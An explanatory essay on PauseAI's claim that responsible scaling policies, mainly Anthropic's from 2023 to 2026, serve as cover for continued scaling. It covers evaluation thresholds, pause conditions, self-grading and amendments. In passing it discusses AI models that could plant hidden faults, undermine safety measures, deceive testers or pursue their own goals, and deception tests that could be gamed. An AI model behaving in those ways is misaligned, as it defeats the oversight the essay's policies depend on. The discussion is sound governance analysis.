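# PauseAI's charge that responsible scaling policies are cover for continued scaling

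## Anthropic's 2023 policy and PauseAI's demand for a halt

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company will test its models for, and what protections it needs before it builds or releases stronger ones. Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power, more data or better methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023. PauseAI, a protest group then four months old, wanted governments to halt the training of more powerful general AI. In 2023 and 2024 it argued that such policies were cover for continued scaling because they did not bind the companies, the companies judged their own compliance, and training continued.

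### How a responsible scaling policy works

Much of the idea came from the researcher Paul Christiano, working with an evaluation group called ARC Evals until late 2023 and now called METR. An evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with a weapon or acting on its own. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that states the level of AI capability a developer's current protections can handle, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things: the test results that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, the protections that contain the risk, the testing procedure, the response if protections fall behind (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises.

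METR hoped RSPs would appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the evaluations are accurate enough, development halts where dangerous capabilities appear and otherwise continues. That is a large "if", as METR itself emphasized. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

Anthropic (2023) filled in this outline with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The policy covers only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a degree of danger with two kinds of safeguard.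 Containment measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, mainly the theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and determine whether Anthropic may train it. Whether Anthropic may deploy the model depends on deployment measures, which address harm from people using it.

| Level | What a model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
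| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, channels for reporting faults |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security against non-state attackers; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Expert attempts to extract dangerous help, which must fail; automatic detection of misuse |
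| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

ASL-3 mattered most in practice, because Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and saw a real risk that the next generation would reach ASL-3. A model belongs at ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic counted an ability even if it emerged only after extra work costing less than 1% of the original training, because anyone who stole the weights could cheaply train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

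Before training such a model, Anthropic promised security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could not do so without significant expense. Before release, world-class experts would have to spend many dozens of hours on each subject area trying, and failing, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Every form of access had to pass the same test, including any service that lets customers retrain the model. Anthropic would also use software to look for misuse by customers and its own staff, and keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to restrict its work within a year or two.

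Anthropic's 2023 policy left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined, and Anthropic compared the scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". The company promised to define ASL-4, with tests for its warning signs, before first training an ASL-3 model. An early sketch described ASL-4 models as replicating in the real world or becoming the main source of national security risk in some field. Anthropic guessed that a company would need an "affirmative case" that such models would not try to undermine its safety measures before it could run them.

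### What happens when a test triggers

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during a training run. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more hardware, so it doubles if a new technique gets the same result from half the computing power.

A model tested only at intervals could become dangerous between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic set its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should start to trigger at 100. (The units are invented, but the ratios are Anthropic's.) A model that Anthropic tested at 99 units would score just below the threshold at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, and training would continue until the next test at 396. That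 test would trigger at nearly four times the intended compute, but still about a third short of the dangerous level.

The policy sets the threshold for autonomy at passing half of a set of tasks. The appendix gives five sample tasks, each meant to take a competent human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model must plant a hidden fault in another language model. The model gets ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and passes if it succeeds at least once. So if the model in the example passes two of the five tasks at 99 units and three at 396, it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic described these tasks as placeholders, and it had not yet published its tests for biological weapons.

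If the ASL-3 containment measures already exist, Anthropic applies them and training may continue. If they don't, Anthropic must pause training and work out how dangerous the model is. The analysis might find that the test was too cautious and the model is far from ASL-3 risk. Anthropic then writes new tests, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model is close to ASL-3 risk, training stays paused until the security measures are in place. If the model has already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic must lock down the weights immediately while its chief executive, its head of information security and others decide whether to delete them. Whenever training resumes with a model at the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic must first have kept its promise about ASL-4, and it must still put the deployment measures in place before release.

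Anthropic's 2023 policy provides for a conditional pause, which begins when a model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards and ends when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic committed to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Customers would keep the models they already had. The company's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since amended the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April of that year.

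The pause in Anthropic's policy was very different from the one PauseAI wanted. Version 1.0 openly stated that the goal was to make the use of more powerful models safe, not to prohibit them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government that autumn, presented the pause as temporary and as an incentive, because solving the safety problems would allow further scaling.

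### PauseAI and its proposal

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a Politico report, Volpicelli (2023) counted five protesters, one of whom carried a placard rejecting a 10 percent risk of extinction. In its notice for the protest, PauseAI (2023) called on governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause development until they were sufficiently prepared. This was four months before Anthropic had a scaling policy, but the notice already named Anthropic, along with Google, among the companies racing Microsoft to build the most powerful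 systems.

More small protests followed through the summer in London, New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands. The movement had no legal form yet. According to PauseAI's *Legal information*, PauseAI US was registered in California in January 2024, and the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global was founded in February 2024. PauseAI US is a separate legal entity run by Holly Elmore. Elmore's *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* explains that Elmore worked as an individual organiser before incorporating it. Elmore's 2023 statements therefore come from a leading figure in the movement, but predate any incorporated PauseAI organisation.

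The group set out its demand in a proposal that it has revised over time. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty signed by all UN member states and an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) The proposal would also ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. The ban would cover a system if it had more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers could expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images, would be exempt.

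To catch violations, PauseAI proposed tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. It thought the supply chain for AI chips was concentrated enough to make this workable. It argued that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause immediately, but that a treaty was needed because no country or company would hold back for long while its competitors went ahead. PauseAI set no end date for the pause. It acknowledged that the problem of controlling such systems might be unsolvable, in which case it would never permit training them. It also wanted strong democratic control in place before anyone built even a provably safe system.

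### The protests around the Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought 28 countries and the leading AI companies to Bletchley Park for the summit that PauseAI had asked for in May. PauseAI held two protests around the summit. The first was an international day of action on 21 October. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, reported plans for the group's "biggest protest yet", a gathering in London's Parliament Square to call for a global moratorium.

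A post promoting the day, *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), announced events in seven countries and listed unsettled questions about whether a pause would help. One was "hardware overhang", the worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and AI progress would leap ahead once it ended. The post was confident on only one point, that the risk from AI was unacceptable without a pause. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported that the protests went ahead.

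On 1 November the group protested at Bletchley. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* described a small group gathering at six in the morning. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described them in the rain beside high metal fences, among police, with placards reading "Don't race if you don't know how to steer".

In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) demanded an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. It asked policymakers to forbid companies from building a superintelligence, and to apply regulation and hardware restrictions before training begins. Its demands on the companies were milder. PauseAI accepted that they were caught in a race and did not ask any of them to drop out alone. It asked them to support a pause publicly, in principle, and to show that they would prefer not to build the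 technology if that were a viable option. A company could therefore comply while still training models, as long as it told governments that it wanted to be stopped.

Inside the summit, Anthropic's chief executive was presenting the scaling policy as a model for governments. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) describe its "if-then structure": if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. He called RSPs a prototype for regulation and said they were no substitute for it.

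### Who must show what

Both plans set thresholds in computing power. Anthropic's policy requires another test after a fourfold increase, and training continues unless the test finds a problem. PauseAI would prohibit training above 10^25 operations unless someone has first shown that the system will be safe. Anthropic runs its own tests and decides what the results mean, whereas PauseAI would leave approval to an international agency.

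The burden of proof matters because in 2023 nobody could meet it. Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 of its policy that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible. A rule requiring such evidence would have stopped training beyond GPT-4 until researchers could produce it, while a rule that waits for evidence of danger lets training continue without anyone knowing whether the models are safe. Anthropic's policy does shift the burden as models become more dangerous, but only once the company reaches the higher levels. At ASL-3, experts must try and fail to extract catastrophic help from a model before its release, and ASL-4, as sketched, would require a positive argument that the model is safe.

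Whether that is acceptable depends on how much warning one expects. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, granted that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world. He still thought it defensible to continue with a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger, since the current risk was low and stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. PauseAI wanted the restrictions in place before training because the spread of a new capability is very difficult to control once it exists.

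## What PauseAI said, and whether the policies could stop scaling

PauseAI's leaders said a lot about testing AI models for danger but very little about the company policies that rely on those tests. In three long conversations between October 2023 and April 2024, neither Elmore nor Meindertsma mentioned responsible scaling policies by name. Their case against the policies therefore has to be inferred from what they said about evaluations, the right moment to pause, and the companies.

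### Elmore and Meindertsma on testing

In jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, posted on the online forum LessWrong just before the protests of 21 October 2023, Elmore complained of a "bizarre situation" in which critics had to prove that AI was dangerous. She thought developers should instead have to prove that it was safe to go on. Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought the usual approach works well enough for most AI: companies release a product, people find the faults, and governments make the companies fix them. Elmore replied that a powerful AI's early mistakes might be too big to correct this way, and doubted that there was any safe way to learn whether a very capable system was safe.

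By early 2024 Elmore had turned to the companies' methods. Shortly before a protest at OpenAI on 12 February, Elmore said in The Inside View's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that people who cared about safety had joined the companies and come to believe that the way to achieve it was "to develop and then do evals". If each step is small enough, the tests may catch a danger in time, but the company still has to build something without knowing that it is safe. Elmore considered this just a form of development. This is the closest the interviews come to calling the policies cover for scaling.

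The interviewer then raised the idea of a conditional pause, or one whose timing advocates would choose strategically. Elmore thought this made no sense, and compared it to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is. Elmore argued that anyone who knew where it was would already have solved much of the problem.

Elmore also had practical reasons for wanting the pause early. If governments halt training when the best models are just short of dangerous, someone who breaks the rules with spare computing power, or who finds a better algorithm, could build a dangerous model during the pause. If the halt comes much earlier, the same violation or discovery would probably still fall short. Public opinion was another reason, because people quickly get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them and grow attached to products they use every day. A threshold that looks frightening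 in advance may therefore look ordinary by the time a model reaches it.

Elmore thought a legal threshold capping capabilities would be a tolerable second best, as would almost anything else that slowed development. Under such a cap, a model that could run a town by itself would count as unsafe.

Meindertsma made a more technical case in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (25 April 2024). He welcomed the pre-release tests in President Biden's executive order on AI and similar measures proposed at the Bletchley summit, but thought them insufficient because a company could still create a dangerous system and keep it on its servers. Hackers might steal the weights, or something might go wrong inside the company. The tests would probably miss some capabilities, and users could add others later by connecting the model to outside software,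 as had already happened with GPT-4. He also noted that companies struggled to predict what their next model could do, and that because training runs are so expensive, they had an economic reason to make each new model much larger than the last.

These objections apply more to testing before release than to Anthropic's policy. The policy's tests during training and its security rules partly addressed the worries about large jumps and theft. It offered much less protection against a model that causes harm from inside the company, because the main safeguard against that belonged to ASL-4, which had not been written.

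PauseAI's written proposal likewise held that relying fully on model evaluations was not enough. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*, from 2025 or later, warns that a model could copy or improve itself in the laboratory before any release. But it also calls for the world to press a "Pause Button" when evaluations show that "we're entering the danger zone". This pause would be global and no company would run it, but it would still be conditional. That is hard to reconcile with Elmore's remark about the cliff, because somebody would have to recognise the danger zone from test results.

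### Does the argument against testing hold?

Put together, these statements from 2023 and 2024 amount to roughly the following argument:

1. A company can test a model only once it has trained it, at least in part.
2. Tests can miss dangerous capabilities.
3. Nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes catastrophically dangerous.
4. If a policy restricts training only after a test finds danger, training continues whenever the tests find nothing.
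5. So a company could follow such a policy faithfully and still train a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone knew what it was.

Anthropic would have disputed little of this, since its sixfold safety buffer was a response to the same worry. The disagreement is about whether a buffer is good enough.

Elmore's cliff argument is too strong here. A driver in fog may not know exactly where the cliff is but still know that it is more than a mile away. Likewise, a company doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins if it has good reason to think its current model falls well short of it. A model that fails at a few hours of routine computer work probably can't survive on its own against human opposition. Repeated testing also teaches researchers how test results relate to real abilities, which might reduce the uncertainty. All of this depends on the tests measuring the right things,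 though, so the main question is whether they can miss a dangerous capability.

A defender of the policies partly conceded that point. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, claimed in October 2023 that careful engineers could test capabilities "reliably and robustly" if they also retrained the model to bring out what it could do. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) added that most dangerous capabilities probably rise together, so a test for one gives warning of the others. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. Krueger wrote that new ways of getting more out of a model arrive unpredictably, such as chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model connected to tools and other software may also do far more than the model alone, so the company's testers are in effect competing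 with everyone else in the world to find out what it can do.

Hubinger conceded that his claim had probably been too strong, but he didn't think the problem was that bad. He said such tricks had so far added little compared with scaling, and cited chain of thought as an example. This judgement has aged poorly, since the leading models now rely heavily on written reasoning. His better suggestion was to build the worry into the policy. A company could test whether a model can correct its own errors, the ability that would make elaborate tools effective. Beyond some threshold, it could restrict the model to settings where the company can test the whole system in advance. That helps with release, but not much with things that go wrong in the company itself.

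How much risk remains is a matter of judgement. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. Meindertsma thought there was already more than a 1% chance that the next training run would create a dangerous system, and concluded that the time to pause was now. The two figures measure different things, so someone could accept both and still have to decide whether a risk of a few percent is a reason to stop or to continue carefully.

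### Hubinger's case for a conditional pause

Hubinger's post was mainly about a different weakness, this one in the demand for a pause itself. He wrote it before the two podcast interviews, in response to pause advocacy in general rather than to PauseAI. He thought such advocacy was great for building public support but seemed to "lack any sort of coherent policy position". By contrast, he saw a scaling policy as something a company or government could actually adopt.

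Hubinger distinguished between testing whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and testing whether it would try. He thought that researchers could do the former and could not yet do the latter. His plan made use of this gap:

- Companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain targets for safety and security.
- While models are weak, tests of capability carry most of the load, because a model that can't take over doesn't need to be trustworthy.
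- For models that might be able to take over, the policies state openly that nobody yet knows what evidence would show them to be safe.
- Governments turn the promises into binding law.
- Researchers work out how to test whether they understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and governments make that test compulsory.
- Companies then either pass it or remain blocked until they can.

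Hubinger presented this as one way for things to go well, not as a forecast. He thought it was more likely to succeed than an immediate pause because companies would give up possible future profits instead of present ones, and because the restrictions would apply only where there was a specific, identifiable danger. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can accept it too, since if they are right it will never restrict anyone.

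Hubinger therefore argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the scaling policies. He said that people with no such condition want a stop, a position he sympathised with but thought was not yet realistic. He suggested that the best route to a full stop would still be a scaling policy, with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. He asked campaigners to press more companies to adopt policies, demand outside auditors so that nobody could fudge the tests, and get governments to make the policies mandatory.

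Greg Colbourn, who supports halting AI development but did not write on PauseAI's behalf, found this enraging. "Stop building bigger AIs! It's that simple," he replied in the comments, adding that the details of when and how to restart could wait. He accused the companies of devising complicated frameworks that sounded as if they might eventually lead to stopping but let them carry on with business as usual. Neither Elmore nor Meindertsma made the charge of cover this plainly.

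Colbourn had a point about the start of a pause, which is easy to describe. PauseAI's proposal came to include a limit in arithmetic operations, which is about as concrete as a limit can be. Hubinger's criticism holds for the end of a pause. When Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggested that a company founder might find the proposal frustratingly vague, Meindertsma agreed that it was "a bit vague". He did not know when to resume or how to define the conditions for resuming. PauseAI wanted to wait for provably safe AI, but he could not define that exactly either and was not convinced that anyone could build it. He hoped that mathematicians and safety experts would agree on a standard.

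His defence was that a pause is reversible. If the world pauses too early, it can start again, whereas nobody can undo the creation of a superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to tolerate some vagueness, but a pause is not fully reversible, because people who would have benefited from AI during it don't get those years back. Asked on The Inside View about the difficulty of stopping AI at all, Elmore raised the opposite worry, that development might stop and never restart, and did not know which was more likely.

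Hubinger's plan is vague on the same point. He wanted the policies to contain an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests for the most dangerous models should go. When asked what would make a pause unnecessary, Elmore imagined researchers who could predict a model's behavior from its weights alone, which is close to Hubinger's final test. But PauseAI wanted training to stop immediately until evidence like this existed, while Hubinger wanted it to wait for the evidence only once models were close to being dangerous.

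Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months, warned in the same discussion that Hubinger's plan risked presuming a pause would be temporary, to be lifted "once" the right protections were ready. The protections might prove impossible, and a company that pauses until it believes things are safe still faces the same competitive pressure to avoid pausing and to resume quickly.

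### Can a checklist stop a company?

All of this assumes that a scaling policy would make a company stop when a test triggers a pause. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, doubted it. He objected on LessWrong that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that this was patently false and doubted that Wasil had read the policy. He pointed to its promise to pause, printed in bold, and to the list of safety procedures that followed.

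Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, sided with Wasil. The conditions for training past the ASL-3 threshold were security measures, which Habryka described as things Anthropic could do whenever it liked, regardless of what its models turned out to be like. He could not picture a situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue scaling but could not. He added that when OpenAI promised to devote computing power to safety research while training its next model, nobody would have called that a commitment to pause.

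Hubinger stressed that if a model reached the threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic had promised to stop until it was. He granted that the company could always finish the security work with enough time and effort, and that this was "a relatively weak commitment" to pause. He thought that was reasonable, since a model that has only just reached ASL-3 poses little danger if nobody can steal it. But ASL-3 had no upper limit yet, so a great deal depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4.

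A pause lasts from when a model crosses the threshold until Anthropic has everything it needs to resume. If Anthropic is ready before the model crosses the threshold, there is no pause. For example, if the model crosses in June and the security is ready in September, training stops for three months. If Anthropic starts the security work three months earlier, so that it is ready in June, training never stops.

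Hubinger is right that this is a real condition, because it can force a company that has neglected its security to halt. Taken literally, Wasil's complaint was wrong about ASL-3. But Habryka is right about what kind of condition it is, because Anthropic largely controls *s* through its own spending and planning, and once it has established that a model is near ASL-3, nothing more it learns about the model's character makes the pause longer. The possible deletion of a model already past the dangerous level was a partial exception.

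Wasil had wanted conditions that depend on the model. In an invented example, a model that scored above 20 on one test for deception would have to stay below 10 on a stricter one before scaling could resume. A company could not satisfy such a rule just by spending money, but it might train its model to pass the test without making it more honest. Hubinger thought any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game in this way, so it was better to leave the measure unspecified and say so.

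PauseAI's Elmore and Meindertsma feared that the tests would miss the danger. Habryka's argument applies even if the tests work perfectly, because the company then completes its list and carries on. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was open about this being part of the appeal. In an October 2023 interview, which Adam Scholl quoted in the comments on Hubinger's post, he said that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Christiano thought the policy made a pause more likely if protections fell behind, but he also said that the goal was to avoid ever reaching that point.

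Habryka also thought that calling this a commitment to pause was technically true but misleading. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, similarly acknowledged when Anthropic removed the commitment in 2026 that it had been easy to see the policy as the company "binding ourselves to the mast". He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

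In 2023, the ASL-4 requirements were the most likely to hold Anthropic back for a long time. Christiano expected security against determined states to be extremely difficult, and thought that a positive case for a model's safety would need new science. A company can't get either on schedule just by spending money. But version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy only sketched these requirements. It firmly committed Anthropic only to defining ASL-4 in time, which the company could do whenever it liked, on terms its own board would approve.

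## Who writes, judges and can change the rules

The rest of PauseAI's charge is that the policies do not bind the companies and that the companies judge their own compliance. Much of this is easy to check in Anthropic's documents, which specify who makes most decisions and list every amendment since 2023.

### Who takes the decisions

Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the thresholds with substantial advice from METR, ran the tests and judged the results. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported on compliance each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR had wanted outsiders to be able to check that companies kept their promises, but Anthropic's procedural commitments did not include an outside audit. By version 3.4, in July 2026, Anthropic had added some outside checks but still made the decisions itself.

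| Decision | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Anthropic, advised by METR | Anthropic |
| Testing models | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside testers "as appropriate" |
| Judging the risk | Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose |
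| Changing the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same |
| Outside audit | None among the procedural commitments | A roughly annual check that Anthropic followed its procedures; a review of its risk reports in some cases |

Anthropic could change any part of the policy with its board's approval. In version 1.0, it also envisaged one case for drastically loosening the restrictions, "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, which AI might help to prevent. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition did not count as such an emergency, and a footnote added that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

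In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the exception for competitors to version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024. That version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always had language about revising key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR had suggested such a clause in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, did not include it, so the promise to pause in that policy did not depend on what rivals did.

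### Campos and the missing risk level

Simeon Campos, who founded the French non-profit SaferAI and was not writing for PauseAI, made a fuller case against self-grading than PauseAI's leaders did. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023), he compared the policies with standard risk management, in which someone first decides how much risk is tolerable and engineers then have to show that a system stays below that level. Anthropic's policy set no such level. It did not define how large an increase in risk was substantial enough for ASL-3, and nobody outside the company had any influence over that decision. Campos thought this vagueness let companies oversell their policies and underdeliver, and he suggested renaming the policies "voluntary safety commitments".

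If a regulator sets the limit at one chance in 10,000 per year of an accident that kills a thousand people, outsiders can dispute a company's risk estimate, and the company can't move the limit in response. If the limit is the word "substantially", the company can reinterpret it. Campos's remedy is hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic spent more than nine months, and ran a large randomised trial, trying to learn how much its models would help someone make a weapon, and still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could not show that the risk was low either, so a numerical limit would have made the disagreement clearer but would not have settled it.

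Version 2.0 moved further from what Campos wanted. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer, saying the science was not mature enough to support a precise figure, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The autonomy tasks that would have triggered ASL-3 became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because the new thresholds and safeguards were less precise. SaferAI is Campos's own organisation and applied much the same standard as he had, so its rating is not independent support for his view.

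The lower score also doesn't reflect a change in what triggers stronger safeguards. Version 1.0 required them when a test found danger, while version 2.0 required them when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that danger was absent. In May 2025 the company turned on its ASL-3 protections for that reason, without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold. The newer rule is closer to the burden of proof Elmore wanted, although Anthropic still decided whether its own case was good enough.

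### Rules that Anthropic broke and rules that it rewrote

Anthropic defended the policy by saying that it shaped what the company did, even though the company controlled it. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic reported that the written policy had clarified its priorities and exposed problems it might otherwise have found later. About 8% of its staff were by then working on security or related areas. Anthropic also admitted that strong commitments were hard to make while it was still looking for the right answers.

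The company did break some of its rules. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic listed the places where it had fallen short in the first year:

- Its latest round of tests finished three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as chain of thought.
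- In one subject area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The late tests hardly matter, but the third lapse does, because Krueger had given chain of thought as an example of what testers might miss, and Hubinger's confidence in careful engineers depended on their at least using the methods they knew about.

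The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, which counts in its favour. But outsiders had no independent way to find any lapses the company missed, which is a limitation of self-grading. Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Critics objected that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and had not done so. But Anthropic had withdrawn that promise seven weeks before the release, in version 2.1 of the policy. In the policy's changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic listed a new commitment to review the thresholds whenever it raises the safeguards,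 but did not mention the old commitment that this replaced.

So Anthropic rewrote this rule under its own procedure before releasing the model, and announced the change where few people would look. It had done part of what it promised, since version 2.1 described capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, such as substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguard standards. Much of the case for the 2023 policy had rested on those standards.

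Anthropic made another change on 14 May, eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's protections, so a few employees able to steal the model made little difference. That may well be right. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at the company had believed the standard covered such employees, and that meeting it would have been unrealistic in the time available. Instead of narrowing the requirement, Anthropic could have delayed the release or accepted a breach of the policy.

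### Version 3.0 drops the pause

In October 2024, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, ended the commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic called this a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also carried the remark.

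Karnofsky thought that a unilateral pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies, and that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. He argued that a company would look deluded if it stopped before it could persuade others of the danger, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He still thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he could not specify that situation well enough to commit to pausing.

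Williams and Freund saw more value in the old promise, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

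The new policy has two sets of safeguards. The first is recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop most attacks by states. Anthropic supports these but does not promise to follow them alone. The second is Anthropic's own plans, which include keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

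Part of the conditional pause remains. If Anthropic has a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. Neither promise requires a delay in a close race if even one rival with such a model can't make a strong safety argument. Version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic may still choose to pause for other reasons.

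Anthropic removed a binding requirement from its policy just as its models approached the threshold that would trigger it. The old policy set that threshold at models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Past that point, the company would have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and left only a much higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject, since it had voluntarily published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6.

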